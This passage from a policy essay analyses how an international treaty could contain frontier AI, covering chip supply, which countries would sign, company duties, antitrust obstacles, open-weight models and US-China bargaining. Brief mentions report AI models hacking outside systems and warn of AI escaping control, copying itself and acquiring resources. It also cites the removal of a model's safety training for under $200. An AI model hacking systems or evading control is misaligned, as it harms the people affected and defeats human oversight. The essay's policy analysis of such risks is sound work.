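A blockade would also leave existing chips running. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A country that expected its compute to keep growing at that rate but got no new chips would have 30% of the expected amount after one year and 9% after two. That would ruin its chances in a race, but it could still train large models on the chips it already had.

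So far, China's own chip production does little to relieve this pressure. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output will be equivalent to 23 million. Even Huawei's share of less than 4% depends partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese memory, it could fall to around 1% and stay there through 2028. China probably won't have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia for the rest of the decade.

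But the same output is more than enough to break a fixed cap. Huawei's chips from 2026 alone could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over three days at an H100's efficiency. The chip-making countries could therefore keep China from winning a race and still be unable to keep it below a limit. They could also give up their leverage by exporting chips. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more AI compute than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. China has leverage too, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, and it restricted exports of them in 2025.

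### Where the work could move

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They think a deal between the United States and China without worldwide enforcement would also fail, probably in a couple of years, when the next-closest developer caught up. That developer would need chips, and roughly 18% of the compute installed since 2022 is outside both countries. This is nearly twice China's share, though it is spread across many places.

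This computing power could soon be less scattered. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists plans for data centers of a gigawatt or more in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, totaling almost 24 gigawatts. The largest, in the Emirates, would use 5 gigawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 5 gigawatts could power about 3.6 million H100s, and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need less than 1% of them. Some of these projects may never be built.

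Companies choose where to build data centers mainly for speed, according to research from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank. In its model, opening a 100-megawatt data center in the United States a year late would cost the owner more than $500 million over the site's life, so a company should be willing to pay double the American price for electricity to start a year sooner. The United States and the United Arab Emirates rank highest in the model. If a treaty slowed permits in its member countries, companies would have more reason to build in any non-member country that could supply electricity and chips quickly.

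For now, the American government has considerable influence over AI development abroad. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the government could order them to follow a treaty's rules wherever their machines were. It could also refuse new chips to a country that hosted a banned project. The United Arab Emirates would be more of a threat to an agreement if it took over the machines on its territory or filled its data centers with chips from a country outside the agreement.

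Host countries also matter because foreign companies may rent the chips in their data centers. Chinese companies will have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by the Russian site ServerNews. This year's figure is about 12 times Horinger's capacity. Inspectors who visited only sites in China would miss all of these chips, so host countries would have to let inspectors in or report who was renting them.

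The same goes for countries that chips pass through. Malaysia has no frontier developer, but its trade records with China suggest chip smuggling, and its government could seriously damage a treaty by ignoring such smuggling.

Countries that host AI data centers might join an agreement for protection. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that data centers may attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. This year's war with Iran showed how exposed the Gulf states are when it stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding members with security and access to AI infrastructure, both of which the Gulf states want.

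### Four possible memberships

Proposals for who should sign fall into four main groups. The table uses the shares of compute given above.

| Members | Share of AI compute inside | Who could defeat it from outside | Who would have no say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States and China | About 82% | The next country to build a frontier developer | Everyone else |
| Democracies led by the United States | Between 72% and 90% | China | China and most poor countries |
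| Middle powers | At most 18% | The United States or China | Both superpowers and most poor countries |
| All UN members | Nearly 100%, if all ratified | Possibly nobody | Taiwan, which is not a UN member |

**A deal between the United States and China** is the model behind MIRI's draft. Its great advantage is that only two governments have to agree at first. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other countries to join later because of the two powers' influence or rewards for joining, with sanctions for some that refuse. They also want few governments to be able to change the treaty, so that those governments can update it quickly when new methods appear. The weakness is that other countries would have to obey limits set by two rivals that had just divided control of the technology between them. Within a couple of years, the deal would need other governments to search their ports for smuggled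 chips, and a government that thought the deal was unfair would have little reason to help.

**A coalition of democracies** could start without China's consent. In the Carnegie paper *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have "a narrow window to pull ahead" in building AI infrastructure. They want democracies to gain an advantage, not limit development, but a bloc with most of the compute and nearly every stage of the chip supply chain could also restrain itself for a while. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the American advantage in compute at nine to one and concludes that pacing looks manageable for the United States. He considers what would happen if China pooled its compute, if export controls failed, or if the United States accidentally lost its lead.

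Any of these would put pressure on the coalition to speed up again, which is the main weakness of leaving China out. The coalition could pace development while its lead lasted, but it couldn't halt development for decades. The label is also awkward. Pax Silica, an American-led group meant to secure the supplies needed for AI, includes Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, but also Qatar and the Emirates, which are monarchies. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports that 35 countries signed its declaration on AI opportunity in June. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the project, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction." The group has most of the members a containment coalition would need, but they joined to support AI development.

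**A coalition of middle powers** would try to restrain the superpowers from outside. Middle powers are countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, which have large economies or important industries but can't dominate the world alone. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a general call for them to act together at Davos in January 2026. Researchers connected with the campaign group ControlAI have proposed a coalition that would reject superintelligence and then press the United States and China to join. Most middle powers have no leading AI company to protect, so they would lose less from a limit. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could also stop new chips from reaching either superpower, especially with Taiwan's help.

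Middle powers seem unlikely to blockade the chip trade to force a superpower deal. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix are the three most valuable companies in Asia that aren't state-owned, largely because of the trade their governments would have to stop. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all depend on the United States for their defence. Washington could also retaliate through the supply chain, since ASML's most advanced machines use a light source from its American subsidiary. Even a successful blockade would take a year or two to have much effect. A middle-power coalition could more plausibly write common rules, offer inspectors or bargain over a superpower deal than force one.

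**A universal treaty through the United Nations** comes closest in theory to passing both tests, because a forbidden project couldn't move to a country outside the treaty, and almost every country would have a vote. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in 2023 that he would favour an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. But it would be hard to bring such a treaty into force while it still matters. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests still isn't in force because it needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it. The United States also opposes global AI governance altogether.

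Taiwan would be a problem for any treaty that included China. Inspectors would need access to TSMC's factories, but Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China and would object to making it a member. The IAEA has handled the same problem by applying its nuclear safeguards in Taiwan without treating it as a member state, under an arrangement that includes the United States.

A treaty can also use these models in sequence if it has a sensible rule for when it takes effect. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it covered. Negotiators could use shares of compute in the same way, but the shares are so unequal that a simple percentage would fail. Under a two-thirds rule, the United States could bring the treaty into force with a few tiny partners, and countries could meet any threshold below 90% without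 China. The treaty would have to name both countries as required parties. It could then also require some share of the remaining compute, so that the main chip-making and host countries joined before the limits began.

### What the other countries want

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China largely control the infrastructure it runs on, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). Rule-making is almost as concentrated. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that only seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118, mostly developing countries, belonged to none.

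Few of these governments are asking for limits on frontier AI. Liu and Turobov studied 117 policy and regulatory documents from the EU, the OECD and most of a set of 47 countries and territories. About a third of the references to parts of the supply chain concerned four subjects: public investment, standards and governance venues, rules for hosting data, and national datasets. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese proposal to help developing countries build their own AI capabilities. If these countries joined a treaty that offered only restrictions, they would be giving up capabilities they had barely begun to gain.

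Access to models is the most basic request, and rich countries make it too. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. A hospital in an allied country that relied on one of them would have had no way to appeal. An agreement could promise members continued use of existing models, with exceptions only for specific dangers. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly promises that countries that give up nuclear weapons keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. But many of those countries complain that the nuclear powers have never kept their own promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith.

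Developing countries also want a share of the benefits. The UN advisory body proposed a global fund to help pay for AI, and a treaty could supply computing directly. Stanford HAI counts 17.1 million H100-equivalents worldwide. One percent of that would be 171,000, about twice the capacity of Horinger, and renting that much at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $3 billion a year. A group of rich governments could afford that, and inspectors could monitor the chips in the countries that hosted them. But poor countries would still need electricity, trained staff and software in their own languages to make much use of the computing.

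A vote is harder to grant. If votes were allocated by compute, the United States could decide everything alone. If each of the UN's 193 members had one vote, countries without a frontier developer could set the cap, which neither the United States nor China is likely to accept. The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise. A two-thirds majority can speed up its cuts, but only if it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI treaty could require any change to the cap to be approved by the United States, China and a majority of the other members. That would stop the two powers from loosening the limits by themselves, but it would also slow them down when they needed to tighten the limits. A temporary emergency power like the one in MIRI's draft would reduce that problem.

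## Which companies have to take part, and in what role?

Governments would sign an AI treaty and vote on its limits, but companies would have to do most of what it required, because they own nearly all the frontier models, AI chips and large data centers. A treaty normally binds only states, so each government would have to pass laws applying the treaty's rules to its own companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, member states must make chemical companies declare what they produce, and the states pass those declarations on to inspectors.

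Companies also hold most of the information. The Australian government didn't learn until September that an OpenAI model had entered a Medicare service in June. A minister can promise that nobody in the country will train a model above some limit, but unlike the developers, the minister doesn't know what they are training.

### Developers, chipmakers and cloud companies

A company has to take part if it could defeat the agreement by staying out. Three kinds of company could do that, each in a different way.

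| Company | What it knows | What a treaty could make it do | What happens if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek | What it is training, and what its unreleased models can do | Disclose large training runs and incidents, admit evaluators, stay below the limit | It can build the forbidden model |
| Chipmaker, such as Nvidia or Huawei | How many chips it has made, and who bought them first | Report serial numbers and sales, build secure monitoring into new chips | Unregistered chips reach the market |
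| Cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft | Who is renting chips, how many and for how long | Check customers' identities, report large jobs, cut off violators | A secret project can rent what it can't buy |

Inspectors would need records from all of these companies, because any one company's records could be incomplete or false. Nvidia loses track of chips when buyers resell them, as the smuggling into China showed. A cloud company knows who pays the bill, but the customer may be a front company and may encrypt its work. The developer knows exactly what it is training, but it also has the most to gain from lying about it.

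Cloud companies would also have to report to a common body. Completing a forbidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s. If a customer hid the run by renting 8,000 from each of four companies, each company would see only a large but legal order.

Some companies play several roles. Google designs AI chips, rents out computing power and trains its own models. It has also invested in Anthropic, one of its customers. Google's cloud records would be good evidence about an unrelated customer, weaker evidence about Anthropic, and very weak evidence about Google itself.

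### What companies have signed

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each framework would explain how the company measured severe risks, which risks it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. The companies also promised to hold back models that are too risky, and this promise is still the closest thing to containment that developers from both the United States and China have signed.

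Compliance has been patchy. Four more companies joined the original 16, and METR found in 2025 that 12 of the 20 had published a framework. None of the 12 was Chinese, although Zhipu had signed in Seoul and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, had joined later.

DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the Seoul commitments. In December 2024 they joined a separate set of safety commitments from the AI Industry Alliance of China, along with Huawei and 14 other companies. These companies promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and do safety research. Unlike the Seoul signatories, they did not promise to stop if a model became too dangerous.

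The newest commitments date from September 29, 2026, when President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of oversight that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish. The accord had no deadlines until the companies met Trump's AI task force on December 3. The dates below come from Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

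| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent unintended hacking | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form it by December 31, 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hire one by December 31, 2026 |
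| Independent board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure the company acts on them | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could satisfy the timetable by hiring one on December 31, without anyone having examined a model. The accord is also voluntary and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

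The internal layers help only if executives act on their warnings. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An independent board committee is a useful addition because it might have heard those warnings. But it would still answer to the company, and the accord doesn't require anyone to tell the government about such warnings.

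Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, as Gold (2026) first reported in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. The heads of two big cloud companies, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, attended the lunch where the other executives agreed to it, but neither company signed, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Nvidia, the world's leading AI chipmaker, did sign, but the accord's four layers concern models, so Nvidia has no duty under it to count its chips or make them easier to monitor. A treaty modeled on the accord would cover only part of what developers need to do and almost nothing that other companies need to do.

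### From a statement to a standards body

Many people inside these companies want more than the accord. The July 2026 statement on pacing, published on the website *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,171 signatories who work at frontier AI companies, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They warn that automated research could advance AI faster than people can understand or control it, so they want the US government to help develop the tools for pacing it.

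Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they didn't want a pause but wanted the option of slowing down later, with help from a third party (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). The request is modest, but this part of containment takes the longest to prepare. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that developers should start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

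Amodei published a fuller plan in September. It has three steps, which companies and governments could take in a different order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits outside evaluators to check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law requires it.
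3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to admitting the evaluators, who will work at its offices on company computers and can publish their findings. Altman said within a day that OpenAI would do the same. The later steps of the plan are harder because one company can admit evaluators by itself, but limiting progress requires its rivals' cooperation, and a global limit also requires China's.

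Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that oversees American brokers. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight for their own version, to be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They now plan to go ahead without that oversight and hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

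Without the government, the AI body would lack the legal backing that makes FINRA work. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and can overrule it. A developer that disliked the AI body's decisions could leave. The body could still write common tests and incident reports that a treaty might later adopt, which would save negotiators a good deal of time.

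### Would the leaders write rules to suit themselves?

The political communication scholar Dave Karpf thinks that Amodei's worries are genuine but that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he objects that Amodei wants the government to require the tests and audits Anthropic already does. Karpf also expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way.

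Karpf is particularly doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks admit supervisors because the government threatens them with heavy fines if they don't. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the industry paid evaluators that much, they would depend on it, and if they earned a fifth as much, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company they were checking. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed.

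This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluators, and the remedy is fairly clear. A law could charge every large developer a fee, have a public agency use the money to hire evaluators, and bar those evaluators for a few years from joining any company they had inspected. In June, Amodei said the government should be able to block dangerous models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). That weakens the charge that he simply wants the industry to regulate itself, though a company can support a regulator and still try to shape its rules.

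Another version of the objection is that complicated rules keep out small competitors. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that Anthropic can afford to understand and obey them while a ten-person start-up can't. Whether that's true depends on how much computing a training run can use before the rules apply, and a high threshold would exempt almost every start-up. If a team of ten evaluators costs $4 million a year, it would add about 3% to the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes about $140 million of rented H100s at $2 per chip-hour. At MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the computing costs only $1.4 million, so the same team would nearly quadruple the total.

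Pacing could also hurt the leaders. A post archived by the newsletter The Code argues that slowing only the best models, without restricting the companies catching up, is bad for frontier developers' business and good for their challengers. That is right if the limit applies only at the frontier and rivals can reach it, but not if the rules reserve licences for companies that already have them, or if the leaders keep using stronger internal models while everyone else waits. Governments should let the leading companies explain what is feasible, but not decide who qualifies.

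### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Even if the leading companies trusted one another, an agreement to slow down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors can break such laws without discussing prices, because customers also lose when companies agree not to improve their products. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to avoid competing on how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust fumes.

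A safety motive may not be a legal defence for companies that agree to limit competition. An American engineering society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument because the Sherman Act doesn't let an industry decide that competition is harmful. AI developers could argue that their case is different, but they would be taking a large legal risk.

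Amodei recognised this in his September essay and asked for a narrow waiver that would let rivals hold certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. On September 18, four consumers filed a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and OpenAI's response as acceptance, and cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and triple damages.

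The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or minutes, and companies can respond to each other's announcements without having made an agreement. Anthropic can legally delay its own training run. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails, because any lawyer would now advise executives to say less about the pace of development to their rivals, and probably in public too.

Companies could still legally slow AI development together in several ways. They are allowed to lobby together for a law that slows all of them. Congress could waive competition law for them, though a waiver limited to safety conversations might not cover a limit on training. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against competition claims. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the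 pandemic. The president would have to choose to use it to slow AI, and Trump doesn't want to.

An American antitrust waiver also wouldn't protect companies in Europe. Constantin notes that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and that its soft protection for competitors' standards covers only sustainability. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), Hanley and Rao call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Their suspicion is reasonable, because rivals allowed to discuss how fast they improve could use that permission to protect their profits. A binding limit set by governments would largely avoid both problems, because companies that obey the same law haven't conspired and don't get to choose the limit.

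### Models that nobody can recall

All these arrangements depend on the developer still controlling its model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't monitor who uses them or fix a dangerous flaw in every copy. Users can also remove the safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of one of Meta's open-weight models for less than $200.

Running a model with one trillion parameters takes at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights, at one byte per parameter. Cloud companies could refuse to run a banned model for their customers, which would stop many casual users. But MIRI's draft treaty doesn't require registration for fewer than 16 chips, so a determined group could run the model on its own chips without registering them.

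How much time this leaves depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. By late July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose performance approached that of the leading American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. This is a rough guide to the open-weight lag, which could be longer if Chinese developers keep their best models private.

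If time horizons double every four months, a model six months behind can handle tasks about 35% as long as the leader's, and a model one year behind can handle tasks about 13% as long. The lag behind the best existing models is probably longer, because companies have stronger models they haven't released.

The lag gives governments a warning period. If a closed model turned out to be able to help someone make a biological weapon, officials might have less than a year before anyone could download a model that could do the same. The lag also limits what the American companies can achieve by themselves. If they stopped improving their models while Moonshot kept improving its own, anyone could eventually download a model as good as the American companies' public ones. Moonshot would probably slow down too, to the extent that it learns from American models, but nobody knows by how much.

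The companies best placed to help have mostly opposed restrictions. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of others urged the US government not to restrict open-weight AI. Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign, though Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban, according to Axios. The signatories have a point, since open-weight models help researchers, small companies and defenders like Hugging Face, though Nvidia also sells the chips that people run them on.

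An agreement could allow open-weight models but require developers to test each one for a short list of dangerous abilities before publishing it, including after testers had tried to remove its safeguards. If a model failed, its developer would have to keep the weights private. Weaker models could stay open. The rule would have to apply before publication, and to every company close to the frontier, because one release would be enough to defeat it. That would require both the US government, which could impose the rule on Meta, and the Chinese government, which alone could impose it on Moonshot.

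## Could the United States and China make a deal and keep it?

Whether the American and Chinese governments would restrict their own AI companies as part of a deal depends on what each wants from AI and what it fears from the other.

### What Beijing fears

In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan on global AI governance. Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay says that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and even threaten human survival, and that no country could manage such risks alone. A shorter version on the journal's website, dated a week after the Shenzhen summit, kept the warning.

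According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that the Chinese term can also mean a looser "intelligence burst", that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down.

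The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. Qing Yuan wants countries to build trust by starting with less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. A cap on training would come last on that schedule. Qing Yuan blames export controls, imposed by countries the essay doesn't name, for destroying the trust that joint risk assessment and limits on military AI would need.

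China's regulators have worried about losing control of AI for some time. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a 2024 safety framework said future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with humans for control. In May 2026 regulators told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behavior. But Beijing also means something broader by control. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that in September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, listed six AI risks and put threats to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" first.

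China has still not been receptive to American calls to slow AI development. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September essay as "fearmongering". In an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Li Yuhua compared a joint slowdown to the Hongmen banquet, a feast in 206 BC at which the host's adviser plotted to kill the guest. Li expects that shared model tests and chip monitoring would turn American industry standards into international rules and leave China less room to catch up. Chinese experts quoted in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) think both sides of the American debate over slowing down want to contain China.

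### What Washington wants

President Trump's main stated interest is staying ahead of China. In September he dismissed fears of human extinction as "things that won't happen" and put the American lead at about a year (Mills, 2026, *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge. Bessent wants AI companies held accountable but also wants to stay ahead of China. He has named weaponization and runaway AI as the two risks that need the leaders' attention, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. Runaway AI is close to what worries Qing Yuan.

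The administration is less clear about how to keep its lead. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes two camps. One thinks that recursive self-improvement may soon give the leading country a decisive advantage, and that the United States must therefore deny China chips now. The other, which includes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expects gradual progress and would rather keep China dependent on American technology.

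Trump has sided with both. In August 2025 he let Nvidia and AMD resume some chip sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December he approved sales of the more powerful H200 (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). In November 2026, days before he left for Shenzhen, his Commerce Department closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent American chips in foreign data centers. Later that month he lobbied for Huang's return as Nvidia's chief executive.

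### The lead is the problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight even though war hurts both sides, which means some settlement would leave both better off. One of his answers is what he calls a commitment problem, in which nothing stops the side that grows stronger from demanding better terms later. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared he would use the stronger position they gave him to demand more.

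AI poses the same problem. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100 points, and that the United States and China would split them 70 to 30 if they raced today. Accidents and danger from racing would reduce each side's share by 10, leaving 60 and 20. A deal could save the 20 lost points, so either side could get up to 20 more than it would from racing. The table shows what happens if their relative strength changes while a deal is in force. The numbers are made up.

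| | US gets from racing | China gets from racing | Most the US could get from a deal | Most China could get from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| If China catches up | 40 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| If the US pulls further ahead | 80 | 0 | 100 | 20 |

If China caught up, it would reject any split that gave it less than 40. The United States would then get at most 60, which it could get by racing from the start, so it has no reason to sign. If the United States pulled further ahead instead, China would get at most 20, which is no better than what it could get by racing today.

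Inspectors can't solve this, because the stronger side would be openly asking for new terms rather than cheating. In this example, a deal can survive only if the balance shifts by less than 20 points, the total that the two sides would lose by racing. If each side would lose 25 points, a deal could survive a shift of almost 50. A deal can therefore survive a larger shift when the governments are more afraid of the race.

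The United States and the Soviet Union failed to solve a similar problem in 1946. The American delegate Bernard Baruch offered to give up his country's atomic bombs once an international control system was working. The Soviet Union, which had none, wanted the bombs destroyed first, because Baruch's plan would have made it stop work on its own bomb while the Americans still had theirs. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the two countries did not cap their long-range missiles until 1972, when they were roughly equal. The United States now has about nine times China's compute, which puts it closer to its position in 1946 than in 1972.

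### Threatening to squeeze China

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that China won't accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They think the United States should be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to bring about a mutual deal.

The most obvious threat the United States could make is to restrict China's access to chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 almost a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting chips abroad and another 7% from smuggling. If China lost both, the American advantage in compute would grow from sixfold to tenfold. Rhodium Group estimates that it would be twelvefold in 2027 if the United States also cancelled its licences for H200 sales. By 2030 the gap could be from fivefold to 17-fold, depending on how many chips China makes. The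 threat is therefore strongest in the next year or two, and will be weaker later if China's factories produce many chips.

China can retaliate with export controls of its own. It produces 99% of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in chips and military equipment, and its export controls helped force Washington to retreat in last year's trade war. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Beijing responded to the November chip rule by extending its pause on some mineral controls while keeping the option to retaliate. The American government has already shown that it fears retaliation. In 2025 it held back new export controls in response to Chinese cyberespionage to protect the trade truce, according to Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026).

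A threat to restrict chips also has to come with a believable promise not to restrict them if China complies. If China expects the restrictions whatever it does, it gains nothing by signing. It has reason to doubt such a promise, because the United States has traded chip access for revenue, with no sign that it asked for any limit on Chinese AI in return. *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (The National Interest, 2025) argues that the United States got little from the H200 deal. For chip controls to be useful in a negotiation, the United States would need to publish what China must do to have each one lifted.

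Goldstein and Salib had earlier proposed that both countries back one leading laboratory, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025). That would address the commitment problem more directly, since neither country could fall behind a shared project. But each would have to give the other its best methods and trust it not to run a second laboratory in secret.

### Cooperating while keeping the controls

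Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He argues that the United States can risk slowing down only if China doesn't catch up in the meantime. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies' main task is to avoid squandering their lead in compute.

This solves the problem for the United States but makes it worse for China. If the controls work, American strength grows while the deal is in force, as in the last row of the table. China might still agree to share incident reports or safety tests, which would barely affect the balance, but it has little reason to accept a cap on training that comes with a permanent shortage of chips. Li notes that Amodei compared a speed limit on frontier AI to the American and Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons. But the missile agreement those talks produced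 froze two arsenals of similar strength, and the United States didn't control the Soviet supply of steel as it seeks to control China's supply of chips.

The controls are more useful for supporting a slowdown that China doesn't join. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The American company could give up some of that speed and still keep pace.

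On his figures, a fairer bargain also seems possible, in which both countries accept the same cap on compute for frontier research and the United States relaxes its controls as China accepts inspection. If the United States has nine units of compute, China has one, and each may use half a unit for research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run AI for businesses, hospitals and the army, 17 times as many as China. China would get a chance to match the United States in research but would still be able to run far less AI. China might still refuse because it thought an American army with 17 times as much AI was too dangerous, and the United States might refuse because its hawks would object to giving up any research lead. But this deal comes closer to giving each side what it says it wants than one that preserves the whole gap.

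### Agreeing when to brake

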